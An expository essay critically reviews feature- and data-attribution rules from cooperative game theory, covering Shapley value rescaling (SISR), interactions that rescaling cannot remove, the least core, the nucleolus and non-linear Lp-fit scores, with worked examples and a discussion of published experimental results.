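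Rescaling also works for some backup systems. If two generators work independently, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, at least one works with probability 0.98. Their Shapley values are 0.54 and 0.44. Rescaling with T(x) = −log(1 − x) makes the game additive, because the first generator cuts the risk of a blackout tenfold, the second fivefold, and both together fiftyfold. An engineer would probably find those factors more useful than the Shapley values.

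In an exactly T-additive game, each player's score on the original scale is what that player produces alone. For a coalition with only one member, the definition gives T(v({i})) = γ(i), so β(i) = v({i}), which can be found without a regression. These scores may not sum to the total gain. In the multiplication example they are 1 and 2, which sum to 3, although the gain is 5. Getting 1.93 and 3.07 takes the extra step of dividing the 5 in proportion to γ.

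The taxi game shows the same thing more starkly. Give each rider their solo fare as a score, and let T be a power, T(x) = x^d:

| Riders | Actual fare | Estimate, d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 18 | 13.4 | 12.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 42 | 48 | 42.4 | 42.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 42 | 54 | 43.7 | 42.0 |
| All three | 42 | 60 | 44.1 | 42.0 |

As d grows, the estimates approach the actual fares, while the scores stay at 6, 12 and 42. These scores describe the game very well, but they sum to 60, so they cannot be used to bill the riders for a ride that costs 42. On the new scale, by contrast, rider 3 has 99.8% of the total γ at d = 5, and rider 1 has less than 0.01%. Any report of a T-additive model's scores therefore has to state which scale they are on.

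The scores also leave out a lot unless they are reported with the curve T. If all players are alike and each extra player adds something, the game is always T-additive, with T(worth of k players) = k and γ = 1 for everyone. Suppose one, two and three identical generators produce a total of 0.01, 0.99 and 1, while in a second group the totals are 0.01, 0.02 and 1. If one of the three generators fails, the first group loses almost no output and the second loses nearly all of it. Every generator has γ = 1 in both groups, and only T differs.

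### Joint effects that no scale can remove

The majority game is not T-additive. A single voter produces 0, the same as nobody, so γ(1) = γ(2) = T(0) = 0. Voters 1 and 2 together produce 1, so T(1) = γ(1) + γ(2) = 0. Then T(1) = T(0), so T is not increasing. The taxi game is not T-additive either. Riders 1 and 3 pay the same as rider 3 alone, so γ(1) would have to be 0, but rider 1 alone pays 6.

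Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades in the context of two-factor experiments. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) uses the example of a memory test with two conditions and two delays. Recall drops faster in one condition than in the other, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster there, because recall is only an indicator of the information left in memory. Loftus draws four increasing curves that might relate recall to that information. The difference in forgetting remains with two of them, disappears with the third, and reverses with the fourth. No increasing curve can remove an interaction if the lines on the graph cross or touch, whichever factor is on the horizontal axis.

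In a two-player game, lines cross when a player helps in one situation and harms in the other. If player 1 has Shapley value φ(1) and the pair has joint-effect term w, player 1 adds φ(1) − w/2 alone and φ(1) + w/2 when the other player is present. These have the same sign exactly when |w|/2 < |φ(1)|. A new scale can therefore remove the joint effect if and only if |w|/2 is smaller than both |φ(1)| and |φ(2)|.

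In the multiplication example, half the joint effect is 1, which is smaller than both Shapley values (2 and 3), so a new scale can remove the joint effect. In the office occupancy game, half the joint effect is 0.20 in size and light's Shapley value is only −0.04, so no new scale can remove it. Statisticians have a version of this test for experiments with two main effects and an interaction. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia Marques et al., 2014) states that the smallest of these three effects is always uninterpretable.

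In the majority and taxi games, the lines only touch. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such cases "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on two values being exactly equal, which data can rarely establish. If a single voter produced 0.01 instead of 0, and the third voter added 0.01 to a pair, the majority game would become T-additive. A tiny change would not make the office game T-additive.

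Wagenmakers and colleagues also reviewed 66 significant interactions published in the 2008 volume of a journal on ageing. Only four were crossover interactions, which rescaling cannot remove, and most of the others were borderline. When they gave a questionnaire to 100 psychology students and faculty members, only four recognised a removable interaction as such.

Games with more players must meet more conditions. Suppose two lists contain the same number of coalitions, and each player appears as often in one list as in the other. The two lists then have the same total γ score, so if every coalition in the first list is worth at least as much as its partner in the second, none can be worth more. The majority game fails this test with the lists {1, 2}, ∅ and {1}, {2}, because {1, 2} is worth 1 and {1} is worth 0, while ∅ and {2} are both worth 0. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide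 in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) presents a theorem by Kraft and others that uses conditions of this type, called finite cancellation, to characterise the orderings that an additive probability can represent. Checking only that a comparison stays the same when both sides gain the same members is not enough.

Whether to use a new scale depends on whether the outcome's original unit matters. A psychologist studying memory has no agreed unit to preserve, and Domingue et al. (2022) warn that regressions often find spurious interactions when the outcome's scale does not suit the model. A power company, however, wants to know its output in megawatts. A suitable T can make two generators' contributions equal even when the second adds only 1% to the output of the first.

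### Learning the scale from the worths

Usually nobody knows the right T in advance. She's method, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression or SISR, estimates it together with the scores. It minimises

Σ over coalitions S of weight(S) × [ T(v(S)) − Σ γ(i) over the members of S ]²

with the Shapley weights from the additive fit. (In practice, the infinite weights of the empty and the full coalition become a large finite number.) There are three constraints:

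- T must be increasing. It needs no formula, since the sum only uses its values at the measured worths.
- The squares of the γ scores must sum to 1. Without this condition, setting T and all the scores to 0 would give a perfect fit.
- At most s players may have a non-zero score. The analyst can set s or let a statistical criterion choose it.

The algorithm starts from a multiple of the original worths and then alternates between two steps.

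The first step improves the scores while holding the transformed worths fixed. It moves the scores slightly in the direction that reduces the error, keeps the s largest in absolute value and sets the rest to 0 ("hard thresholding"), then rescales them so that their squares again sum to 1. It repeats this until the scores settle.

In the second step, the algorithm holds the scores fixed and updates T. It adds up the scores in each coalition and orders the coalitions from lowest to highest worth. If the totals in this order are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the middle two are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with their weighted average, which is 0.45 if the weights are equal. This procedure, called pool-adjacent-violators, finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to the totals. Long before SISR, Kruskal chose monotone transformations by least squares to simplify the analysis of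 factorial experiments.

The "global convergence guarantees" in the abstract sound stronger than the theorem, which covers only the first step, with T fixed. In that step, the error never rises between updates, whatever the starting point, and successive updates get closer together if the step size is strictly below a limit. The published algorithm sets the step size exactly at that limit. The second step cannot raise the error either, so the error of the whole procedure converges. But the limit on non-zero scores and the fixed sum of squares make the problem non-convex, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

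A more basic difficulty is that the constraint on T uses only the order of the worths. In the multiplication example, the worths are 0, 1, 2 and 5. Logarithms give γ scores in the ratio 1 to 1.58, but a ratio of 1 to 100 also fits perfectly, with T(1) = 1, T(2) = 100 and T(5) = 101. Any positive scores fit if the second is larger than the first. Adding players adds comparisons, which usually narrow the range of possible scores but don't always leave a single answer.

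Ties also cause problems. The algorithm replaces "increasing" with "non-decreasing", and its constraint doesn't apply to coalitions with equal worths. As written, it allows a perfect fit to the majority game, with each voter scoring 0.58 and transformed worths of 0, 0.58, 1.15 and 1.73 for zero to three voters. But this T isn't a function, because worths of 0 and 1 each have two transformed values. A program that gives equal worths the same transformed value avoids this, but it can then fit the taxi game perfectly by giving rider 3 all the credit and making T flat from 0 to 12.

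### The simulations

In the first simulation, She tested whether SISR could recover six true curves, including a square root, a logarithm and an exponential, with ten players. The estimated curves followed the true ones closely. However, the true γ scores were in the proportion 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the simulated worths, though random, were sorted into the right order. Scores in the proportion 1, 3, 9 and so on would put all 1,024 coalitions in the same order and also fit them perfectly, with a very different T. Since these solutions have the same error, the close match must depend partly on where the algorithm starts and how it moves.

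In a winner-takes-all game with 20 players, where a coalition is worth the highest number among its members, the estimated scores had a correlation of 1.00 with the estimated T evaluated at each player's true value. Both estimates come from the same fit, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The tests with noise are more informative. Three players had equal γ scores, all the others had 0, and the true T was a cube root. SISR had to find the three players and estimate their scores. Alignment is 100 times the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated scores. All results are averages over 100 runs.

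| Noise level | 10 players: alignment | 10 players: true players found | 25 players: alignment | 25 players: true players found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.6 | 100% | 87.9 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100% | 70.5 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 97.9 | 100% | 65.5 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 66.2 | 80.7% | 52.1 | 62.0% |

SISR is good at finding the players that matter, even with a fair amount of noise, but much worse at measuring how much they matter. The three players should have equal scores, and giving all the credit to one of them would still produce an alignment of 57.7, so 65.5 is a poor result.

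In She's study, the T that SISR estimated from the R² worths of predictor subsets curved more sharply as the correlation between predictors increased, and broke into separate pieces when only a few of the 15 predictors mattered. The apparent effect of irrelevant predictors may come partly from small samples. The study's first regressions used five observations per predictor, which would be 75 here, and in a sample of that size an irrelevant predictor typically raises R² by about 1/74 of the variance still unexplained. This increase is smaller when good predictors are already present, so it is not additive. Still, a curved estimate does not prove that the game is non-additive, because many curves can fit an additive game equally well.

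Birnbaum (1982) raised a related objection to psychologists who fitted a monotone transformation to their data and then tested for interactions as if the transformation had been known in advance. SISR has even more freedom because it fits a separate value of T for each distinct worth. A good test would be to hide some coalitions, fit T and the scores to the rest, and check the predictions for the hidden ones. The SISR paper doesn't report such a test.

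### What causes the rank and sign changes

The strongest claim for SISR is that it corrects "severe rank and sign distortions" in ordinary Shapley values. This is puzzling, because when a game is exactly T-additive, ordinary Shapley values preserve the order and signs of γ. Suppose γ(i) is at least γ(j). Adding i to any coalition that contains neither player gives at least as high a total as adding j, and since T is increasing, at least as high a worth. The difference between their Shapley values is a weighted average of these differences in worth, so i's Shapley value is at least as high as j's. Similarly, a player with a positive γ raises the worth of every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is positive, and the reverse holds for a negative γ. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same class of games, under the name "monotonically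 transformed modular functions", for choosing training data.

If the game fits SISR's assumption, ordinary Shapley values already have the right order and signs, and only their sizes can be wrong. Yet in the reported experiments, both order and signs change.

Three of them compare two worth functions for the same model:

| Data | First worth function | Second worth function | Change in ordinary Shapley values |
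|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Minus the squared error | exp(−c × squared error) | Distance to job centres goes from minor to leading, and several inputs turn negative |
| German credit risk | Minus the cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error | −exp(c × cross-entropy) | The negative score of residence duration becomes almost four times as large |
| Diabetes diagnoses | Minus the cross-entropy | Likelihood, an exponential of the first | Many inputs nearly match glucose, and the number of pregnancies turns negative |

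The SISR scores barely changed in any of the three rows. This is expected, because the second worth function in each row is an increasing function of the first. It therefore puts the coalitions in the same order, and SISR's constraint uses only that order. The scores would be stable for this reason even if they were wrong.

The changes in the order and signs of the ordinary Shapley values mean that either the games are not T-additive or the estimates contain errors. If the first game in a row were T-additive, the second would be T-additive with the same γ scores, and the order and signs could not change. In the Boston data, c is 50 divided by the largest squared error of any coalition, so a coalition with a tenth of that error has a worth of only e^−5, or 0.007. Nearly all the worth belongs to coalitions with very small errors, and an input that slightly harms those coalitions can get a negative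 score even if it helps others. No single γ can describe such an input. In the credit data, sampling error is another likely cause. The 20 inputs have about a million coalitions, of which the analysis used 1,000. She suspects that sampling explains why the ordinary Shapley values differ from those of an earlier study. The limit on non-zero scores plays a smaller part, as the results for the credit and diabetes data were similar without it.

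In prostate cancer data, She used eight clinical measurements to predict tumour volume, with R² as the worth. The Shapley value and SISR ranked the same two measurements highest. The Shapley value put seminal vesicle invasion third, with more than 10% of the total, while SISR gave it almost nothing. Other checks seem to support SISR. Two stepwise procedures dropped this measurement, and its p-value in the full regression was about 0.6.

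But those checks test whether the measurement adds anything once the others are known. The Shapley value also includes what the measurement adds when some of the others are missing, and a measurement can be informative alone but redundant alongside the others. Whether it should get credit for that depends on the purpose, since a doctor who already has the other seven results can skip it but one who has none of them might want it. The disagreement with SISR also shows that the R² game is not T-additive, because otherwise the two rankings would be the same.

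SISR may still be useful as a compromise for games that are roughly T-additive, particularly if a few players account for most of the outcome. She also suggests adding pair terms on the transformed scale to capture joint effects that T cannot remove, but has not tested this. When the scale is known from the way the system works, as with growth factors or independent backups, using that scale directly is safer. T is then fixed, so the γ scores are unique.

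### Rescaling before or after averaging

All these rescalings act on the worths. Analysts explaining a single prediction often rescale the model's output instead, for example from probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The two approaches can give different results because the worths are averages over absent inputs, and the order of rescaling and averaging matters.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study a probit model, which adds its inputs up to an index and turns the index into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose the index is 1 + x1 + x2, where the inputs are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. Consider a person for whom both inputs are exactly average:

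| What is known | Average index | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.66 |
| x1 = 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| x2 = 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1 | 0.84 |

Both inputs score 0 on the index scale. On the probability scale they score 0.135 and 0.048, because uncertainty about the inputs pulls the average probability towards one half, and learning even an average value removes some of that uncertainty. If x1 is slightly below average, its score is negative on the index scale and positive on the probability scale. Kumar and Chandran find that the most important input can also change, and that a yes-or-no decision based on the same model gives another set of scores.

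No increasing T maps one column to the other, because it would have to map a single number to four different ones. SISR rescales the worths after the averaging, so it could not reconcile them either. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example of the same gap, in which a borrower's log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but the log-odds of the average probability are 1.05. Lenders who explain decisions with Shapley values in log-odds should state whether they averaged before or after taking the logarithm.

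## Scoring rules that drop the linearity axiom

Some researchers change the scoring rule instead of rescaling the worths, usually by dropping the linearity axiom. Their rules still give each player one number, but a player's score in a sum of games no longer has to equal the sum of that player's scores in the separate games.

### What linearity is good for

Under a linear rule, riders who share fares over two days each pay the same total whether they settle up daily or once for both days. Under a non-linear rule, combining the two days' accounts can make one rider pay more and another less, even though nobody has done anything differently.

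Linearity also saves a lot of computation. Many models are sums or averages of smaller ones, and the fast algorithms for decision trees score one tree at a time and add up the results. This works only because the Shapley value is linear. In the same way, someone who scores training examples by their effect on each of 1,000 test cases can average those scores to get scores for the whole test set.

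*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that predict several quantities at once, such as the biological age of several organs. Analysts normally compute separate Shapley scores for each output. The paper proves that any rule satisfying the four Shapley axioms must score each output separately, even if the outputs are correlated. Suppose a group T adds 1 to the first output when all its members are present, and the second output never changes. Players outside T are null players and score 0. The members of T must have equal scores for the second output, and by efficiency these add up to 0, so each is 0. Any game is a weighted sum of simple games like this one, each changing a single output, so by linearity the first output never affects the scores for the second.

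The theorem justifies the usual practice for anyone who already accepts the axioms. Letting correlated outputs influence each other's scores requires giving up an axiom, and linearity is the obvious one to drop.

### Doubts about linearity

Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, like Serrano, find additivity less compelling as a norm than the other axioms. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, go further and doubt that importance scores need additivity at all. They point out that one can define a coalition's worth as its accuracy on the whole test set, so there is no need to add up scores over test cases.

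The linearity axiom still matters. Under a non-linear rule, two analysts with the same model and test set can get different scores if one averages scores over cases and the other pools the cases before scoring. They would need some reason to prefer one procedure.

*Set-valued nonlinear analogues of the Shapley value* (1995), an early attempt to do without ordinary linearity, keeps an axiom of the same form but replaces the addition of games with other operations. It studies when such axioms have a solution and when the solution is unique. A solution here is a set that may contain more than one division. The Shapley value and a version of the core (defined below) both belong to the resulting family.

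### Young's theorem

Young (1985) characterised the Shapley value without using linearity, which limits what anyone can gain by dropping that axiom. He used strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's score not fall from one game to another if each of that player's marginal contributions stays the same or rises. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies it.

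A short proof by Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, connects the game of interest to a game in which all players are alike. It uses only the case of unchanged marginal contributions, in which the score must stay the same too. For rider 2 in the taxi game, the chain can look like this:

| Game | Each rider alone | Pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
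| Taxi game | 6, 12, 42 | 12, 42, 42 | 42 |
| Second game | 12, 12, 42 | 18, 42, 42 | 42 |
| Third game | 42, 42, 42 | 72, 72, 72 | 96 |

Take any rule that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic.

1. In both the taxi game and the second game, rider 2 adds 12 to an empty cab, 6 if only rider 1 is aboard and 0 if rider 3 is. Rider 2 therefore pays the same in both.
2. In both the second and the third game, rider 3 adds 42 to an empty cab, 30 to a cab with one rider and 24 to a cab with two. Rider 3 therefore pays the same in both.
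3. In the third game, all riders are alike, so each pays a third of 96, which is 32.
4. Rider 3 therefore also pays 32 in the second game. Riders 1 and 2 are alike there and split the remaining 10.

Rider 2 pays 5, which is the Shapley share, and similar chains give the shares of the other two riders. No step of the argument requires adding two games together.

A non-linear rule must therefore also give up at least one of efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. The main candidates all keep symmetry. Some give up only strong monotonicity, and others give up efficiency too.

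### The core and the least core

The best-known non-linear rules come from the idea that no coalition should get less than it could produce by itself. The efficient divisions that meet this condition form the core. In the three-voter majority game the core is empty, because each pair of voters would have to get at least 1, which requires a total of at least 1.5, and only 1 is available.

The least core makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. It consists of the divisions x that allow the smallest e in

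Σ x(i) over all players = v(N)

Σ x(i) over the members of S + e ≥ v(S), for every coalition S

In the majority game, the only such division is 1/3 each. Every pair then gets 2/3 and falls short by 1/3.

The fares in the taxi game can first be treated as outputs that the riders want credit for. The three riders produce 6, 12 and 42 alone, for a total of 60, but there is only 42 to share. Their individual shortfalls therefore add up to 18, so the largest is at least 6. Only the division (0, 6, 36) gives every rider a shortfall of exactly 6, and under it no pair falls short by more than 6.

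This result is not linear. Scoring the three stretches of the ride separately and adding the results gives the riders 2, 5 and 35, the same as the Shapley value. Scoring the whole ride at once gives them 0, 6 and 36. Yan and Procaccia point out that a weaker form of linearity still holds. If one division has shortfalls of at most e1 in one game and another has shortfalls of at most e2 in a second game, their sum has shortfalls of at most e1 + e2 in the combined game. Here the divisions for the three stretches have largest shortfalls of 4, 3 and 0, and their sum has a largest shortfall of exactly 7, compared with 6 for the least core.

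The least core also violates strong monotonicity. Rider 1 adds 6 to an empty cab and nothing otherwise, both on the first stretch and on the whole ride, but gets 2 for the first stretch alone and 0 for the whole ride.

### Choosing one division from the core

The least core can contain many divisions, and there are two common ways to pick one. The egalitarian least core takes the division with the smallest sum of squared scores. The nucleolus takes the one that minimises the largest shortfall, then the second largest, and so on through all coalitions.

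The difference appears when the taxi fare is treated as a bill again. A group of riders now objects if it pays more than the fare for riding on its own. In the core, rider 1 pays at most 6, riders 1 and 2 together pay at most 12, and nobody pays a negative amount. Yan and Procaccia define the least core so that e is never negative, so when the core is not empty, the least core is the whole core.

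| Division of the fare | Rider 1 | Rider 2 | Rider 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 5 | 35 |
| Nucleolus | 3 | 4.5 | 34.5 |
| Egalitarian least core of the payments | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Egalitarian least core of the savings | 0 | 6 | 36 |

All four divisions are in the core. The last two come from the same rule, applied once to what the riders pay and once to what they save compared with travelling alone. Equal savings of 6 have the smallest sum of squares, but they produce very unequal payments. The nucleolus gives the same division whether it is applied to payments or to savings, but this rule charges rider 1 either 6 or 0 depending on which is used, so it is hard to defend as a way to share costs.

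In a convex game, where a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows, the Shapley value is always in the core but need not be its egalitarian member. The riders' savings in the table form a convex game, and the Shapley value divides them as 4, 7 and 7, while the egalitarian core gives each rider 6. This contradicts a remark by Yan and Procaccia that the two coincide in convex games.

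### What core-based rules make possible

Basteck and Huettner describe the drawback of core-based rules in terms of manipulation. They replace linearity with two conditions. Under the first, a coalition's members must not gain in total when that coalition's worth falls and all other worths stay the same. Under the second, reallocation-proofness, a coalition's members must not gain in total by shifting worth among their own subgroups, provided the shift leaves the coalition's own worth and all outsiders' marginal contributions unchanged. For any number of players except two, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies both conditions along with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. The nucleolus satisfies all of these except reallocation-proofness.

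The majority game shows what can happen without it. Suppose voters 1 and 2 sign a contract under which either of them pays a fine of 1/2 for acting without the other:

| Coalition | Worth before | Worth after |
|---|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | 0 | −1/2 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |

Voter 3 adds as much to every coalition as before, so the Shapley value still gives each voter 1/3. But the core, which was empty, now contains only (1/2, 1/2, 0). Voter 3's share under the least core and the nucleolus therefore falls to 0 because of a contract between the other two voters.

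In machine learning, the players are input variables, so they can't reallocate worth by contract, but an analyst can do so by changing the inputs. Basteck and Huettner imagine a drug company that wants its treatments to look important in a health model. The company could rebuild the model's inputs to move explanatory worth from one treatment variable to another. Under a reallocation-proof rule, such a shift can't raise the treatments' total score.

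Staying in the core can also conflict with rewarding improvement, which requires that no member of a coalition loses when that coalition becomes more productive and nothing else changes. Young showed that with five or more players, no rule that always picks an allocation in the core can guarantee this. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998) extends the result to four players and shows that infinitely many rules satisfy both conditions with three.

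### The least core for features and training data

Yan and Procaccia accept these drawbacks for economic reasons. If a company buys data from several sellers, a group paid less than its worth might leave and sell elsewhere. They also cite a 1988 study by Williams, in which the core predicted how people divide payments in markets better than the Shapley value did. These arguments apply better to real sellers than to a model's inputs, which can't leave.

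Computing the least core exactly means checking every coalition, but the problem can be solved on a random sample instead. The sample has to grow roughly in proportion to n/δ², where n is the number of players, for the resulting division to violate the least core's condition for at most a share δ of coalitions, with high probability. This doesn't limit how badly the condition is violated for those coalitions. For the nucleolus, any similar guarantee provably needs a sample that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/3) in the worst case.

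Further experiments compared the least core with two Shapley estimators, using the same number of sampled coalitions for each method. Each experiment ranked training examples by score, removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring ones a few percent at a time, and retrained a classifier. On 200 artificial examples, the least core was clearly better at finding both valuable and harmful data. On 600 photographs of dogs and fish, it did slightly better than the stronger Shapley estimator.

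These tests used at most 50,000 coalitions, whereas the stronger Shapley estimator needed 2.17 million before it converged on the artificial data. The comparison is useful for someone with little computing power, but it can't show whether exact least core scores rank data better than exact Shapley values.

Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, replicated the work and confirmed some of these results but not others. They too found that a small sample of coalitions was enough to satisfy most of the conditions, and that the least core was better than the Shapley estimates at finding valuable examples. For harmful examples, the two were about equally good. On the photographs, the gaps in accuracy were half a percentage point or less. On the artificial data, leaving out one example at a time worked about as well as the game-theoretic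 methods, which suggests that the test was too easy to separate them.

The results for bad data were worse. Yan and Procaccia had reported that as they added noise to some examples, the least core gave a growing share of the total to the clean ones. In the replication, that share barely changed. Yan and Procaccia had also tested how well the least core finds flipped labels, but compared it only with random selection. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado added Shapley estimates to the comparison, and these detected about 50% more of the flipped labels than the least core did. They would use some form of Shapley value to find outliers and perhaps the least core to find useful examples.

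They also doubt that the scores would work as payments. Most scores are close to 0, and many examples can change rank when the analyst retrains the model. A seller's price would then depend on the random seed, which would be unfair.

### Scores from other measures of error

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the least core but drops efficiency as well as linearity. Under efficiency, when a coalition gets more, everyone else gets less, so the least core's limit on shortfalls also limits how far a coalition's share can exceed what it adds by joining all the other players. That amount may be very different from what the coalition produces alone, so this upper limit makes little sense if the shares are meant to approximate the game.

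Their scores instead come from a direct fit to the worths of all coalitions. They choose a score x(i) for each player and a common intercept b that minimise

Σ over all coalitions S of | v(S) − b − Σ x(i) over the members of S |^p

With p = 2, an error twice as large counts four times as much, and with p = 5 it counts 32 times as much. In the limit p = ∞, only the largest error matters. If several sets of scores then tie, the rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

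The least-squares fit, p = 2, gives the Banzhaf value. Each group of other players forms one coalition with a given player and one without, so the player's best score is the average worth of coalitions with the player minus the average worth of those without. This difference is the plain average of the player's marginal contributions to all coalitions, which is the definition of the Banzhaf value. Unlike the fit behind the Shapley value, this one weights all coalitions equally and need not match the worth of any coalition exactly.

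For the taxi game, the scores are (1.5, 4.5, 34.5) with p = 2 and (0, 6, 36) with p = ∞:

| Riders | Fare | Estimate, p = 2 (intercept 4.5) | Estimate, p = ∞ (intercept 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 42 | 39 | 39 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 42 | 40.5 | 39 |
| 2 and 3 | 42 | 43.5 | 45 |
| All three | 42 | 45 | 45 |

With p = ∞, every estimate is off by 3. The scores are the same as in the least core, where five estimates fall 6 short and the other three are exact. An intercept of 3 raises all the estimates and halves the largest error. The intercept also keeps the scores unchanged when the same constant is added to every worth.

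The Banzhaf scores add up to 40.5, so they don't divide the fare exactly. The p = ∞ scores happen to add up to 42, but in other games they won't match the total. In the majority game, every p above 1 gives each voter 1/2, for a total of 1.5.

Li and colleagues prove that all their rules with p above 1, including p = ∞, have these properties:

- Players who make the same marginal contributions get the same score.
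- A player who never lowers the worth of a coalition does not get a negative score, and one who never raises it does not get a positive score.
- If a new player adds the same amount c to every coalition, that player scores c and nobody else's score changes.

With three or more players, only p = 2 gives a linear rule. With two players, all these rules agree with the Shapley value.

They exclude p = 1, which minimises the plain sum of the errors, because it violates the last property. In their example, two players produce 3 and 2 alone and 1 together. One of the best fits gives both a score of 0 with an intercept of 1.5, and its errors add up to 4. A third player then joins, who adds 1 to the worth of every coalition. The smallest possible sum of errors is now 8, which an intercept of 2 and scores of 0 for all three players achieve. The rule selects the smallest scores among equally good fits,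 so the third player gets 0 despite always adding 1.

### Ranking players and the inclusion AUC

Li and colleagues want the scores to put useful players first. They measure this with the inclusion AUC (area under the curve). An analyst adds the players one by one, from the highest score to the lowest, and sums the group's worth after each addition. In the taxi game, any order that starts with rider 3 gives 42 + 42 + 42 = 126, while the order 1, 2, 3 gives 6 + 12 + 42 = 60. All the rules above rank rider 3 first, so they reach the maximum. In the majority game, every order gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

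If a game is additive, sorting players by score, highest first, gives the best inclusion AUC. The first player's score counts in all n sums, the second player's in n − 1 of them, and so on, so the largest scores should come first. For other games, sorting by Shapley value, Banzhaf value or least core amounts to replacing the game with an additive approximation and finding the best order for that approximation.

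Li and colleagues prove that this can go badly wrong for the Shapley value. For three or more players, they sort all possible rankings into at least two groups. For any game and any of these groups, adding some second game leaves every Shapley value unchanged but puts all the best rankings for the sum in that group. The group containing the best ranking therefore can't be determined from the Shapley values.

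They attribute the problem to linearity, since any game whose Shapley scores are all 0 can be added to another game without changing that game's scores. But any rule that gives one number per player loses information, and their own scores have a similar limitation. For any game and any finite p above 1, subtracting the best additive fit leaves a remainder with a score of 0 for every player. Adding any multiple of this remainder to an additive game leaves the scores unchanged, but a large enough multiple can change the best ranking.

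Their second argument is a pair of four-player games found by random search, with worths between −10 and 10:

| Game | Ranking by Shapley value | Inclusion AUC | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of the two | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30 | 0 |

The Shapley value finds the best ranking in each game but the worst possible ranking in their sum. Linearity alone does not explain this, because the Banzhaf value is also linear and does much better on the sum. It ties players 1 and 3 ahead of players 2 and 4, which gives an inclusion AUC between −7 and −2, depending on how the ties are broken. The best rankings in the two games are also exact opposites. If the games shared a best ranking, it would also be best for the sum, because a ranking's inclusion AUC in the sum is the sum of its inclusion AUCs in the two games.

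### How much the non-linear scores help

To test the scores on real models, Li and colleagues trained a small model of five boosted decision trees on each of 12 datasets. They scored the inputs for 100 predictions per model and averaged the inclusion AUC. The worth of a set of inputs was the model's expected output given only those inputs.

They compared six non-linear rules with 11 linear ones. The non-linear rules were the egalitarian least core and the scores for p = 1.5, 2.5, 5, 10 and ∞. The linear rules were the Banzhaf value and ten Beta Shapley values, which average marginal contributions with different weights for small and large coalitions. The ordinary Shapley value is one of those ten. In the results below, higher is better:

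| Dataset | p = 5 | Best non-linear rule | Banzhaf value | Best Beta Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture phases | 10.77 | 10.82 (p = 10) | 10.32 | 10.28 |
| Theorem proving | 33.50 | 33.68 (p = 10) | 31.52 | 30.56 |
| Wave energy | 18.09 | 18.09 (p = 5) | 17.77 | 17.65 |
| Jannis | 27.27 | 27.27 (p = 5) | 24.53 | 24.21 |
| Spam emails | 26.74 | 26.74 (p = 5) | 26.67 | 26.83 |
| Superconductors | 31.67 | 31.95 (least core) | 31.58 | 31.64 |
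| Letters | 2.48 | 2.59 (p = 10) | 1.85 | 1.44 |
| Handwritten digits | 4.84 | 4.84 (p = 5) | 4.78 | 4.52 |
| Eye state | 4.40 | 4.40 (p = 5) | 4.35 | 4.44 |
| Wine quality | 2.89 | 2.89 (p = 5) | 2.84 | 2.68 |
| Elevators | 8.04 | 8.15 (least core) | 8.01 | 8.12 |
| Credit | 3.29 | 3.38 (p = 2.5) | 3.37 | 3.36 |

A non-linear rule came first on 10 of the 12 datasets. Six of those wins were by less than 2%, and the larger ones were on the gesture, theorem-proving, Jannis and letter data.

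Picking the best rule after seeing the results makes both the linear and the non-linear rules look better than they would in practice, where a user has to choose one in advance. The results for p = 5 are more convincing because this single rule beat the Banzhaf value on 11 datasets and the best of all 11 linear rules on eight. But p = 5 was identified as a strong choice only after the results were known, so it needs testing on new datasets.

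The results also don't show that the other rules did worse because they are linear. The rule with p = 1.5 is non-linear too, but it did worse than the Banzhaf value on ten datasets and better on only one. With p = ∞, the rule did better than the Banzhaf value on only four. Giving large errors more weight seems to help, up to a point. Perhaps an ordinary least-squares fit often makes its largest errors on coalitions with unusually high worths, which a good ranking should reach early.

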